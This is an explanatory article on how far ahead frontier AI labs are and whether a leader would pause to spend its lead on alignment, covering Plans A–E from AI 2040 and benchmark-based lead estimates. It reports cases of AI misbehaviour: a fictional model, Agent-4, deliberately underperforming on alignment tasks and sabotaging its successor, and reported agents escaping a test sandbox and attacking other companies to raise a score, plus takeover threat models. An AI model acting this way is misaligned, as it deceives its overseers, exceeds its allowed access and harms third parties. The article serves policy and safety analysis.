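# Lead time at the AI frontier and whether leading labs would spend it on alignment

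## What a lead is and what it means to spend it on alignment

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. At most times one lab is somewhat ahead of the rest, and its lead time, or lead, is how long the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The leader could spend some of that time on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, before building anything more capable. People disagree about whether a leading lab would do this while its rivals remain free to continue at full speed, and about how much good it would do.

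Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its researchers already use its newest model every day, but the safety team notices that the model does worse on certain alignment tasks than its general ability would predict. The model might have goals of its own and be deliberately underperforming, or the result might mean little, since AI models are erratic. The lab could carry on and keep its six-month lead, but it might then be building its next system with the help of a model that works against it. Or it could pause for three months to investigate, which would cut its lead to three months and might show that nothing was wrong.

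*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from the AI Futures Project, contains a tighter version of this case. The leading company, OpenBrain, finds that its model Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as though the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have its predecessor design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one of the story's endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 is in fact misaligned, and *AI 2027* considers it very plausible that nobody would have caught this.

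Real executives now describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarized their dilemma as "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control".

### Why the choice gets harder as AI does more of the research

Misalignment already occurs in forms that people can stop. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken out of a sealed test system during a cybersecurity evaluation, got online and attacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a better score, whereas OpenAI's staff had wanted to measure a skill. The company then paused training. The graver worry is misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control that humans cannot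 take back.

Using AI to do AI research might bring such systems about quickly. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. People still direct the work. The industry calls the far end of this process recursive self-improvement, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, defines as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

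Forecasters mark the stretch in between with a milestone called the automated coder, an AI system that can do all of a frontier lab's coding work. The takeoff is the period from that milestone to AI capable of taking control from humans. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has its automated coder in January. By September it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about fifty times human speed, and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, though limited computing power for experiments slows it down. These numbers are fictional and nobody has observed anything like them, but the scenario shows why the timing of a pause matters so much to people who expect a fast takeoff. A lab that paused for one week that September would give up what used to be a year of progress in exchange for one more week to examine a system its staff can barely follow.

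At some point a lab may hand off the management of further AI development and its safety to AI systems. People then depend on those systems being aligned, because the systems also do the work of keeping their successors aligned. People therefore have to do any checking of their own before the handoff, which can happen without anyone deciding on it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 already controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including the cybersecurity meant to contain threats, by the time the safety team raises the alarm. The idea of handing over authority is contentious inside real labs. Lotz cites reporting that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected both that idea and the account of his company behind it.

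### Four ways to spend a lead

A lab spends its lead when it accepts a smaller one for the sake of safety. It can stop training more capable models, train them more slowly, move computing power and staff from capability work to safety work, or continue safety work while a rival overtakes it. A package of measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 includes examples of all but the last.

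A complete stop would cover everything that makes the next model more capable, but a lab can pause only part of that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that the company did not halt its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will win back some of the delay. A reader commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have turned its computers to post-training, the later stage that refines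 a model, anyway. A six-week pause can therefore use up much less than six weeks of lead.

Training more slowly can mean smaller steps between models or longer gaps for checks. Anthropic's version is experimental. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it immediately for safety, security and alignment research. If leader and rival would otherwise progress at the same rate, a lab that works at half speed for four months loses two months of lead, the same as if it had stopped for two months. Slowing down gives its safety staff more calendar time to think than stopping does, but the lab's models keep getting more capable during that time.

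A lab can also move resources from capability work to safety. UA.News reports that by the time of the announcement, dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than a hundred others were on their way. A developer's safety tax is the capability, time or money it gives up to make a system safer. One would expect a transfer this large to carry some safety tax, but it may not carry much. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that labs underinvest in alignment so badly that shifting resources towards it would benefit them even on selfish grounds. If that is right, moving the first few hundred people doesn't reduce the lab's lead at all, and a count of safety staff is poor evidence that a lab has sacrificed anything. The lead starts to shrink only when additional safety work no longer benefits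 the lab itself.

Letting a rival overtake gives up the most, and few people inside labs defend it. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post puts the usual objection in numbers. Suppose a lab believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops powerful AI quickly itself, and only 60% if someone else does. Stepping aside would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. Those figures are illustrative, and a lab choosing its own would be tempted to overrate itself. The objection also doesn't apply to a pause that ends while the lab is still ahead. Stepping aside could have benefits, too. A lab that no longer had to stay ahead could devote all its computing power to alignment, share its findings freely, and show governments that its warnings were sincere by giving up its lead, though the new leader might ignore the findings. Amodei thinks a safety-minded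 company does more to raise standards across the industry when it leads, though he grants that it still has some influence from behind.

### Delaying a release is different from delaying development

Delaying a product's release doesn't by itself spend a lab's lead, though labs often present the delay as a sacrifice for safety, and it may be one. The lead depends on what the lab can build, and the lab may still be using the unreleased model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor. If it does this for three months, it will be as far ahead as it was at the start, and possibly further, because rivals have had no chance to study the model or train their own systems on its outputs.

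The difference between the two kinds of delay also matters for oversight. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government's AI safety institute before "deployment", but it defined deployment as external deployment only. It can therefore use its most capable systems internally for months without the government knowing about them and still keep its promise. Agent-4's sabotage takes place entirely inside the company, so keeping the model off the market would not have prevented it.

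Holding back a product does guard against another danger, misuse by customers. Anthropic had reason to fear this with Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's announcements, Amodei later wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He may well be right about the market, where competitors had four months to catch up with a product nobody could yet buy. But Anthropic's lead in capability would have shrunk only if the lost sales and customer feedback slowed its next model, or if the company also slowed its internal work.

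The pretraining delay of November 2026 is the reverse case. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, so customers would have noticed no pause. Tech Trenches finds this suspicious, because the products arrived on schedule and the delay affected only a training run that nobody can see. But a real delay in development would look the same at first, because the models on sale came from earlier training and the next generation would not be due for months. Tech Trenches has a stronger objection about verification, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It does concede that a prospectus filed in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay.

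A fair test of any such announcement is whether the lab's next model will be later or less capable than it would otherwise have been. Outsiders can seldom tell with confidence.

### Who else has to slow down

How much of its lead the leader loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do during the pause, which depends on what binds them. At one extreme, nothing binds them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, observed in August 2026 that the frontier seemed half-paused even though there was no formal agreement to slow down.

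Voluntary pledges, such as Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators (outside experts with the access of an employee), can influence other companies. But a company can withdraw its pledge, and rivals that never made one aren't bound by it. Lab employees seem to recognize these limits. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

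Domestic coordination means regulation, or a binding agreement, that slows all the frontier labs within one country. Amodei wants American law to do this, partly by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, an American leader would no longer have to fear its American rivals, but it would still fear Chinese ones. Siegler's list of measures that would in effect slow the race includes a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. But a check on release alone would let every lab keep building and using more capable models internally, so it would do little for a leader that wanted to pause development.

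An international agreement would cover the foreign rivals too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines another, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

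Coordination is weak when no enforceable rule or agreement makes rivals slow down as the leader does. Voluntary pledges and laws that govern only product releases therefore count as weak coordination. A domestic law governing development itself solves this problem among the labs it covers, though a foreign rival close behind can still make the leader hurry. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still proposing such a law. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warned that without a much more alert government, the world will stay on course for what the group calls Plan C or Plan D, in which the future depends on the heads of the labs.

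### Would a leader do it, and would it help?

Whether a lab would spend its lead on alignment is a separate question from whether doing so would help. A lab might spend its whole lead and learn nothing that changed the outcome. It might also refuse to spend three months on alignment even if that would be enough time to expose a model like Agent-4.

The people closest to the subject disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei holds that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks reaching very small risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, even allowing for the labs' hopes of speeding up safety research with AI. If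 so, a few months would be nowhere near enough to make the risk very small, but they could still help by making a large risk somewhat smaller. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly because it would show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

The size of the lead strongly affects whether a leader would spend it on alignment. The six-month lead in the opening example is generous, since Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a lead that short might lose first place if it took three months to investigate a suspicious model.

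## The forecast that the leading lab will spend almost none of its lead

Some forecasters who have thought carefully about that choice expect the lab to keep going. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes several ways the United States might respond as superintelligence approaches. Five of its six authors estimated how likely each response was, and all five thought Plan D was the most likely. In Plan D, the labs race at nearly full speed and give safety a small share of their resources, so the leader spends almost none of its lead. The authors don't recommend this plan, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's account of the scenario, reports that they call it "atrocious".

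A lab acting alone could instead follow Plan C and spend part of its lead on safety. The authors think this is less likely than racing and don't expect it to add much time. One of them, Eli Lifland, estimates that the takeoff would last only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, but he gives Plan C a much better chance of avoiding misaligned takeover.

### Where the plans came from

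The letters come from an earlier piece by co-author Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans by how much political will they require, since more will allows more time. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Plan C requires only a willing company, which uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment and then hands off to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way.

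In Plan D the company's leaders have little interest in the problem. A small internal team does what it can with limited computing power, using the company's AI systems for safety research and preparing for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E hardly anyone is working on the problem, and the most useful thing to do is build political will. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. After also considering how likely each plan was, he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where a great deal depends on the company's own staff and leaders.

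*AI 2040* keeps Greenblatt's plan letters but changes what they stand for, so his earlier figures don't carry over. Plan B becomes a plan to sabotage China's AI programme. Plan D is now defined by speed and resources instead of how much support the safety team has. Under it, the labs race at close to maximum speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and anything less counts as Plan E. A company whose chief executive sincerely worried about takeover and gave safety 5% of its computing power, but refused to slow down, would fall under Plan D in *AI 2040*. It would be hard to place in Greenblatt's scheme, where Plan D means that the leadership barely cares.

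The meaning of Plan C changes less. Greenblatt describes it by the size of the lead, while in *AI 2040* the leading lab slows down for at least a month without domestic regulation. *AI 2040* adds a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation causes a slowdown of at least two months, and a Plan S, which halts frontier development indefinitely.

### A pause that doesn't last

*AI 2040* tells Plan C as a story. A new president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. A group of middle powers, including Britain, France, India and Japan, pushes hard for a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. The talks fail because China insists on verifying American compliance itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its datacentres.

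By this time the leading American lab is about to automate its research fully. It reluctantly pauses, and competitors catch up while China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they could spend 20% of their computing power on safety research and "still move comfortably faster than China". AI systems go back to building better AI systems, and the authors refer the reader to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next.

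So the leading lab does spend its lead, on a pause that ends once its rivals have caught up. The result is still better than an all-out race if the companies keep their word, because the 20% of their computing power they promised is twenty times the minimum for Plan D. They can commit that much because of America's lead over China. By then the leading lab has lost its own lead over its American competitors, and Hamamoto mentions nothing in the story that would stop one company from quietly spending less than the others. The president's promise of regulation also puts the story close to Plan C+, so a leading lab without government help may face harder conditions.

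The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". They think a few months is too little for safety teams that are small, rushed and overoptimistic about their own work, and they don't expect real labs to do even this well. Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen have drafted a roadmap for a responsible leader with a lead of 1 to 12 months. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, an online summary, says they assume the leader's executives would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but would still lean towards pressing on. Greenblatt and Larsen say that misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely result even with such a leader, and that they expect labs in practice to do something "much less reasonable".

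### The race in Plan D

Under Plan D, nobody has to change course. The president promises light regulation, and the policy towards China is to reach superintelligence first. The labs automate their research as fast as they can and call this "responsible scaling". They publish long documents about their models and brief officials and outside auditors.

In the forecast, the labs have an automated coder in early 2030, and research on AI software runs at five times its present speed. By the middle of the year, a superhuman AI researcher has raised that to 25 times. Late in the year, the labs develop AI that outperforms the top experts in every field, which raises the speed to 250 times, and then a superintelligent AI researcher, which raises it to 2,000 times. General superintelligence arrives in early 2031, when research is running 10,000 times as fast as today. The whole sequence takes about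 a year, during which people do an estimated 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A.

The authors think the world is heading roughly this way. Larsen told Axios' *First look* that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo", and contrasted development spread over perhaps a decade with development that takes "just a single year". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi writes that the world was on the path of Plan D before Claude Mythos and mostly still is.

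The authors' first objection to Plan D is the risk of losing control of the AI systems. They also worry that even well-aligned superintelligence would be aligned to someone, and that a chief executive or president might find it too tempting to become a dictator. Their third fear is that China, Russia and other countries would see an American intelligence explosion coming and go to war to avoid being dominated. Extra alignment work by the leading lab could greatly reduce the first danger, but it would do little about the other two and might make a would-be dictator's AI more dependable.

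### What the authors expect from each plan

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table gives the supplement's figures as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026. The authors occasionally revise the scenario.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
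| B: sabotage of China's programme | about 2 years (cyber only) or 3 (physical) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading lab spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of odds from five authors. The other figures are Lifland's medians across the different ways each plan might go, assuming someone attempts it from early 2029. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

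Most of the forecasters think Plan D is the most likely single path but probably won't happen, so the last column isn't a firm prediction of what a leading lab will do. Only Larsen gives Plan D as much as 50%. Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean give it 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

Much of the remaining probability goes to plans in which a government changes the labs' situation. To estimate what a leader would do when nobody else makes its rivals slow down, we should set those plans aside and compare Plan C, in which the leader spends some of its lead, with Plan D, in which it races. The authors' estimates range from 10% to 20% for Plan C and from 25% to 50% for Plan D. Given that one of the two happens, each author's chance that it is Plan D must therefore be between 56% (25 out of 45) and 83% (50 out of 60). That makes racing more likely than not on every author's view, but it leaves a chance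 of between about one in six and four in nine that the leader spends some of its lead.

The calculation leaves out Plan E, and including it would make the result worse. It also assumes that private companies stay in charge. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the forecast leaves out a government takeover of the labs, which American law might allow and voters who dislike AI companies might welcome.

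"Almost none" fits Plan D better than Plan C. Five weeks is more than half of a two-month lead and about an eighth of a nine-month lead, the upper end of Greenblatt's range.

### What else changes besides the five weeks

Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 25% for a takeoff of one year to 40% for a takeoff of 1.1 years, which is a little over five weeks longer. If the extra time alone explained the increase, five weeks would add 15 percentage points, a remarkably large effect for so little time.

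We can check this against the next step in the table. Plan C+ has a takeoff 0.4 years (nearly five months) longer than Plan C, but its chance of avoiding takeover is only 5 points higher. At 15 points for every five weeks, the gain would have been about 60 points. Plan A then adds another four and a half years and gains 27 points. The return on time is unlikely to be constant, since a lab would presumably begin with the most urgent problems its staff already knew about. But time alone could explain these figures only if the return dropped very sharply after the fifth week.

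Part of the answer may be that the leader would give up more of its lead than the five-week difference suggests. Both takeoff figures are approximate. If Lifland rounded each to the nearest tenth of a year, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to ten weeks, though even ten weeks would be a short time in which to gain 15 points. Takeoff is also measured only from when a lab has an automated coder. In the Plan C story the leader pauses on the verge of full automation, and any pause before it has an automated coder wouldn't count.

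The share of resources that goes to safety could matter more. If a lab in Plan C devoted 20% of its computing power to safety throughout a 1.1-year takeoff, as the companies in the story offer to do, the total would be 0.22 years of the whole lab's computing power. That is about 22 times the 0.01 years' worth from a Plan D lab that used 1% for a year. A five-week pause in which the lab used everything it had for safety would add only 0.1 years' worth, about half as much as the steady 20%. The gap between the two plans would be smaller if racing labs went well over their 1% minimum, as some might.

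Diverting that much computing power would slow capability work by itself. How much depends on how quickly extra computing power runs into diminishing returns, which nobody knows for a lab run largely by AI. If, for illustration, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, cutting the share for capability work from 99% to 80% would stretch a one-year takeoff to about 1.1 years without any pause. Lifland may not have had this in mind, but the example shows that the same five weeks could come from halting capability work or from dividing computing power differently.

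Executives who would choose Plan C, accepting a smaller lead for the sake of safety, will probably also monitor their systems more closely and listen when the safety team reports something odd. They are also more likely to shelve a model like Agent-4. Their lab would be safer than a reckless one even if neither ever paused. The evidence might matter as well, because executives are more likely to stop if researchers catch a model plainly scheming, and researchers have some hope of fixing a model they can catch. In that case, the pause and the good outcome would both result partly from the scheming being detectable.

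The 15 points come from Lifland's estimates, which compare a world where a lab attempts Plan C with a world where labs race. We can't infer from them what would happen if someone made a racing lab stop for five weeks. That might achieve much less, because the lab would still have the same executives and the same tiny safety budget afterward. By the same reasoning, a lab that moved a fifth of its computing power to safety and took warnings seriously might get most of the benefit while giving up very little of its lead, in which case the amount of lead a lab gave up would be a poor guide to how safe it was.

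### How much the authors disagree

Lifland and his co-authors put the chance of misaligned takeover under Plan C at anywhere from about 20% to about 70%. Greenblatt's estimate is about 20%, Brendan Halstead's is about a third, Lifland's and Dean's are about 50%, and those of Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, are about 70%. Lifland's 50% is lower than the 60% implied by his own table. The individual estimates may rest on looser assumptions than the table does, but the 10-point gap is also a fair indication of how precise the numbers are.

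The estimates of takeover risk vary widely, but they are still useful to a lab deciding whether to slow down because they differ less on how much slowing down would help. Greenblatt, the most optimistic, puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 55%, so moving to Plan C lowers his estimate of the risk from 45% to about 20%, a fall of 25 percentage points. Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic, puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 10%, so his estimate of the risk falls from 90% to about 70%, or 20 points. They disagree much more about whether that would be enough. Greenblatt thinks the leader would cut the risk by more than half, while Kokotajlo thinks it would probably lose control anyway.

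These numbers are informed guesses. Nobody has seen a lab fully automate its own research, so the estimates rest on arguments about how AI systems and executives would behave. The forecasters have good records. thezvi points out that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, and that an early scenario by Kokotajlo about 2026 resembles what happened that year. But those forecasts concerned developments that people could check within a few years. Nobody can check a probability of takeover under Plan C if the labs never try Plan C, and a takeover might leave nobody alive to check it.

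The estimates aren't independent either. The forecasters worked together for a year on a document that argues for Plan A, and that argument is stronger the worse the other plans look. This doesn't mean they skewed their estimates, and the spread between them suggests that they didn't simply agree on an answer. But five of them saying that Plan D is the most likely path is weaker evidence than five strangers reaching that view separately. Their forecast of what labs will do has one advantage over their forecast of takeover, because labs are already making smaller versions of the same choice and outsiders can compare the forecast with what they do.

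### Critics who don't expect superintelligence soon

All of this assumes that AI will soon be able to take over its own development and that the resulting AI could overpower humanity. Many people reject one or both assumptions. thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Lee sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. Joshua Saxe, another critic, asked why nobody had learned from radiologists, whom AI was supposed to replace but hasn't replaced.

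Lee and Saxe object to different things. Saxe's point is about forecasting, and it is reasonable, since confident predictions that AI will soon do all of some skilled job have a poor record. It bears on when the automated coder will arrive and whether one lab's coding work is a good stand-in for everything else. Lee's objection would hold even if the automated coder arrived on schedule. If a superintelligent system couldn't take over the world however clever it was, a lab that raced to build one would be taking a much smaller risk than Lifland's 75%.

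thezvi thinks Lee is wrong, but admits that he hasn't found an argument that persuades people who share Lee's intuition. He also says that anyone who rejects the premise should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, makes a similar concession in *Introducing Plan A*. If AI is only going to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he writes, then "I'm wrong about everything".

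Larsen and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, disagree about when AI research will be fully automated. In the scenario, this happens in 2030 if nobody intervenes, because Larsen thought the odds of it happening by then were roughly even when the project began. Kokotajlo expects it sooner. Around the time of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50%. When *AI 2027* came out in 2025, most of his co-authors expected human-level AI between 2031 and 2035.

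If the critics are right, whether the leader spends its lead matters much less, but the forecast that it won't could still be correct. Executives who saw no danger of takeover would have no reason to give up an advantage to prevent it. However, thezvi notes that the labs themselves expect superintelligence soon. That belief gives their executives a reason to slow down, but it also makes winning look far more valuable.

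## How long the lead is and how much time it would buy

Public test scores suggest that the leading American lab is usually weeks or a few months ahead of the next one. The longest-running comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even 100 days. Seventeen models led the index between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

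Those seven weeks are for individual models, and a lab's lead can outlast any one of its models. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took first place from its own o1-mini. Globaia, a public dashboard that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading lab since GPT-4, so each lab's lead has lasted roughly three months on average. But Epoch treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front by 161.3 to 161.0, but the margin of error on each score is several points wide, so it's impossible to tell from these scores which lab was ahead.

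Converting points into time requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before they answer. At that rate, two points take about seven weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were about one week apart. Google's best public model was six points behind, or a little over five months, and xAI's was twelve points behind, or more than ten months.

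This conversion works better for long trends than for single releases. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was five points behind, which is more than four months of progress at the average rate. Anthropic caught up 47 days later, but it probably didn't do four months of work in that time. It already had Claude Mythos, which it was withholding because of the model's hacking skills, so much of the apparent gap came from Anthropic's decision about what to release.

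### Why public scores can misstate the lead

Tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, show some of what Anthropic was holding back, because CAISI had access to an early version called Mythos Preview. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests how well models write attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best widely available model until June. On a private software engineering test, Mythos Preview scored 80%, GPT-5.5 78% and Opus 4.8 61%. Anyone who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have underrated it, though by how much depended on the task.

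Few outsiders have this sort of access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests of Anthropic's models, notes that evaluators couldn't test the later Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. Even the public model, Fable 5, was hard to score because it declined some requests on safety grounds, and in one widely used set of tests it handed about 8% of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Counting those tasks as failures would give a lower score than accepting the older model's answers, and neither method would show what Fable 5 could have done by itself.

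Release delays distort the publicly visible lead only when they differ between labs. If the leader holds each model back for three months and its rival does so for one, the leader's true lead is two months longer than the public one. The public lead can also overstate the true one, because the rival may be holding back a better model that outsiders don't know about. The leader can correct for its own delay but has to guess its rival's.

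The choice of benchmark matters just as much. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98% on problems from a school mathematics tournament and Mythos Preview scored 95%, a difference well within the margin of error. The problems had become too easy to separate the two models. On the private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. A lab could conclude that its lead had vanished or that it was enormous, depending on which test it looked at.

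### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Chinese labs have remained further behind the frontier than the leading American labs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The estimates for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, show how much the estimated lead depends on the measure used. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of the model's hacking ability on short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing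 firm Artificial Analysis. The table lists these comparisons alongside CAISI's, Z.ai's own claim and Epoch's scores.

| Comparison | American model at about the same level | How much earlier it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
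| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | just below Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

Z.ai's claim is the outlier, and CAISI gives a reason to discount it. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers. AISI regards its seven-month figure as weaker evidence than its four-month one because it ran fewer of the long simulations. A lead of four to seven months seems a fair estimate.

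All of these lags measure past leads. If GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 in June, then OpenAI had a lead of a little over three months when it released GPT-5.4 in March. By June, Fable 5 was the frontier model, and yaroslavvb points out that its lead over GLM-5.2 was greater than the 3.4 months suggest. The length of that lead would become clear only once a Chinese model matched Fable 5. AISI likewise says its own result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

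The same problem affects estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models, which matters because an open model gives every rival a free starting point. Epoch AI put that gap at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. But for the later period it also reported an average gap of eight index points, which is nearly seven months at the frontier's average rate of 14 points a year. The frontier rises in jumps, so the time since the last model with a matching score can be much shorter than the present gap divided by the average rate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months by October 2026.

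A month after GLM-5.2, another Chinese model briefly seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated that Fable 5 was 37 days old at the time and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven, then asked whether the benchmarks were measuring the right thing. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on offensive hacking, it was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That result is also limited, because CAISI based its hacking estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is probably better evidence of a lab's ability to automate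 AI research than skill at building web pages.

Two later reports point in opposite directions. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covered an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on a benchmark called LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15% earlier in the year. A gap of two points near the top of a test could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year, so the percentage is a poor measure of time. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine if new American restrictions work. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in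 between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

A leading lab with no agreement to hold its rivals back can't count its whole lead over Chinese labs as time it could pause. If Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of Moonshot, it loses first place after pausing for two months. It could use the other six months only if something slowed OpenAI as well.

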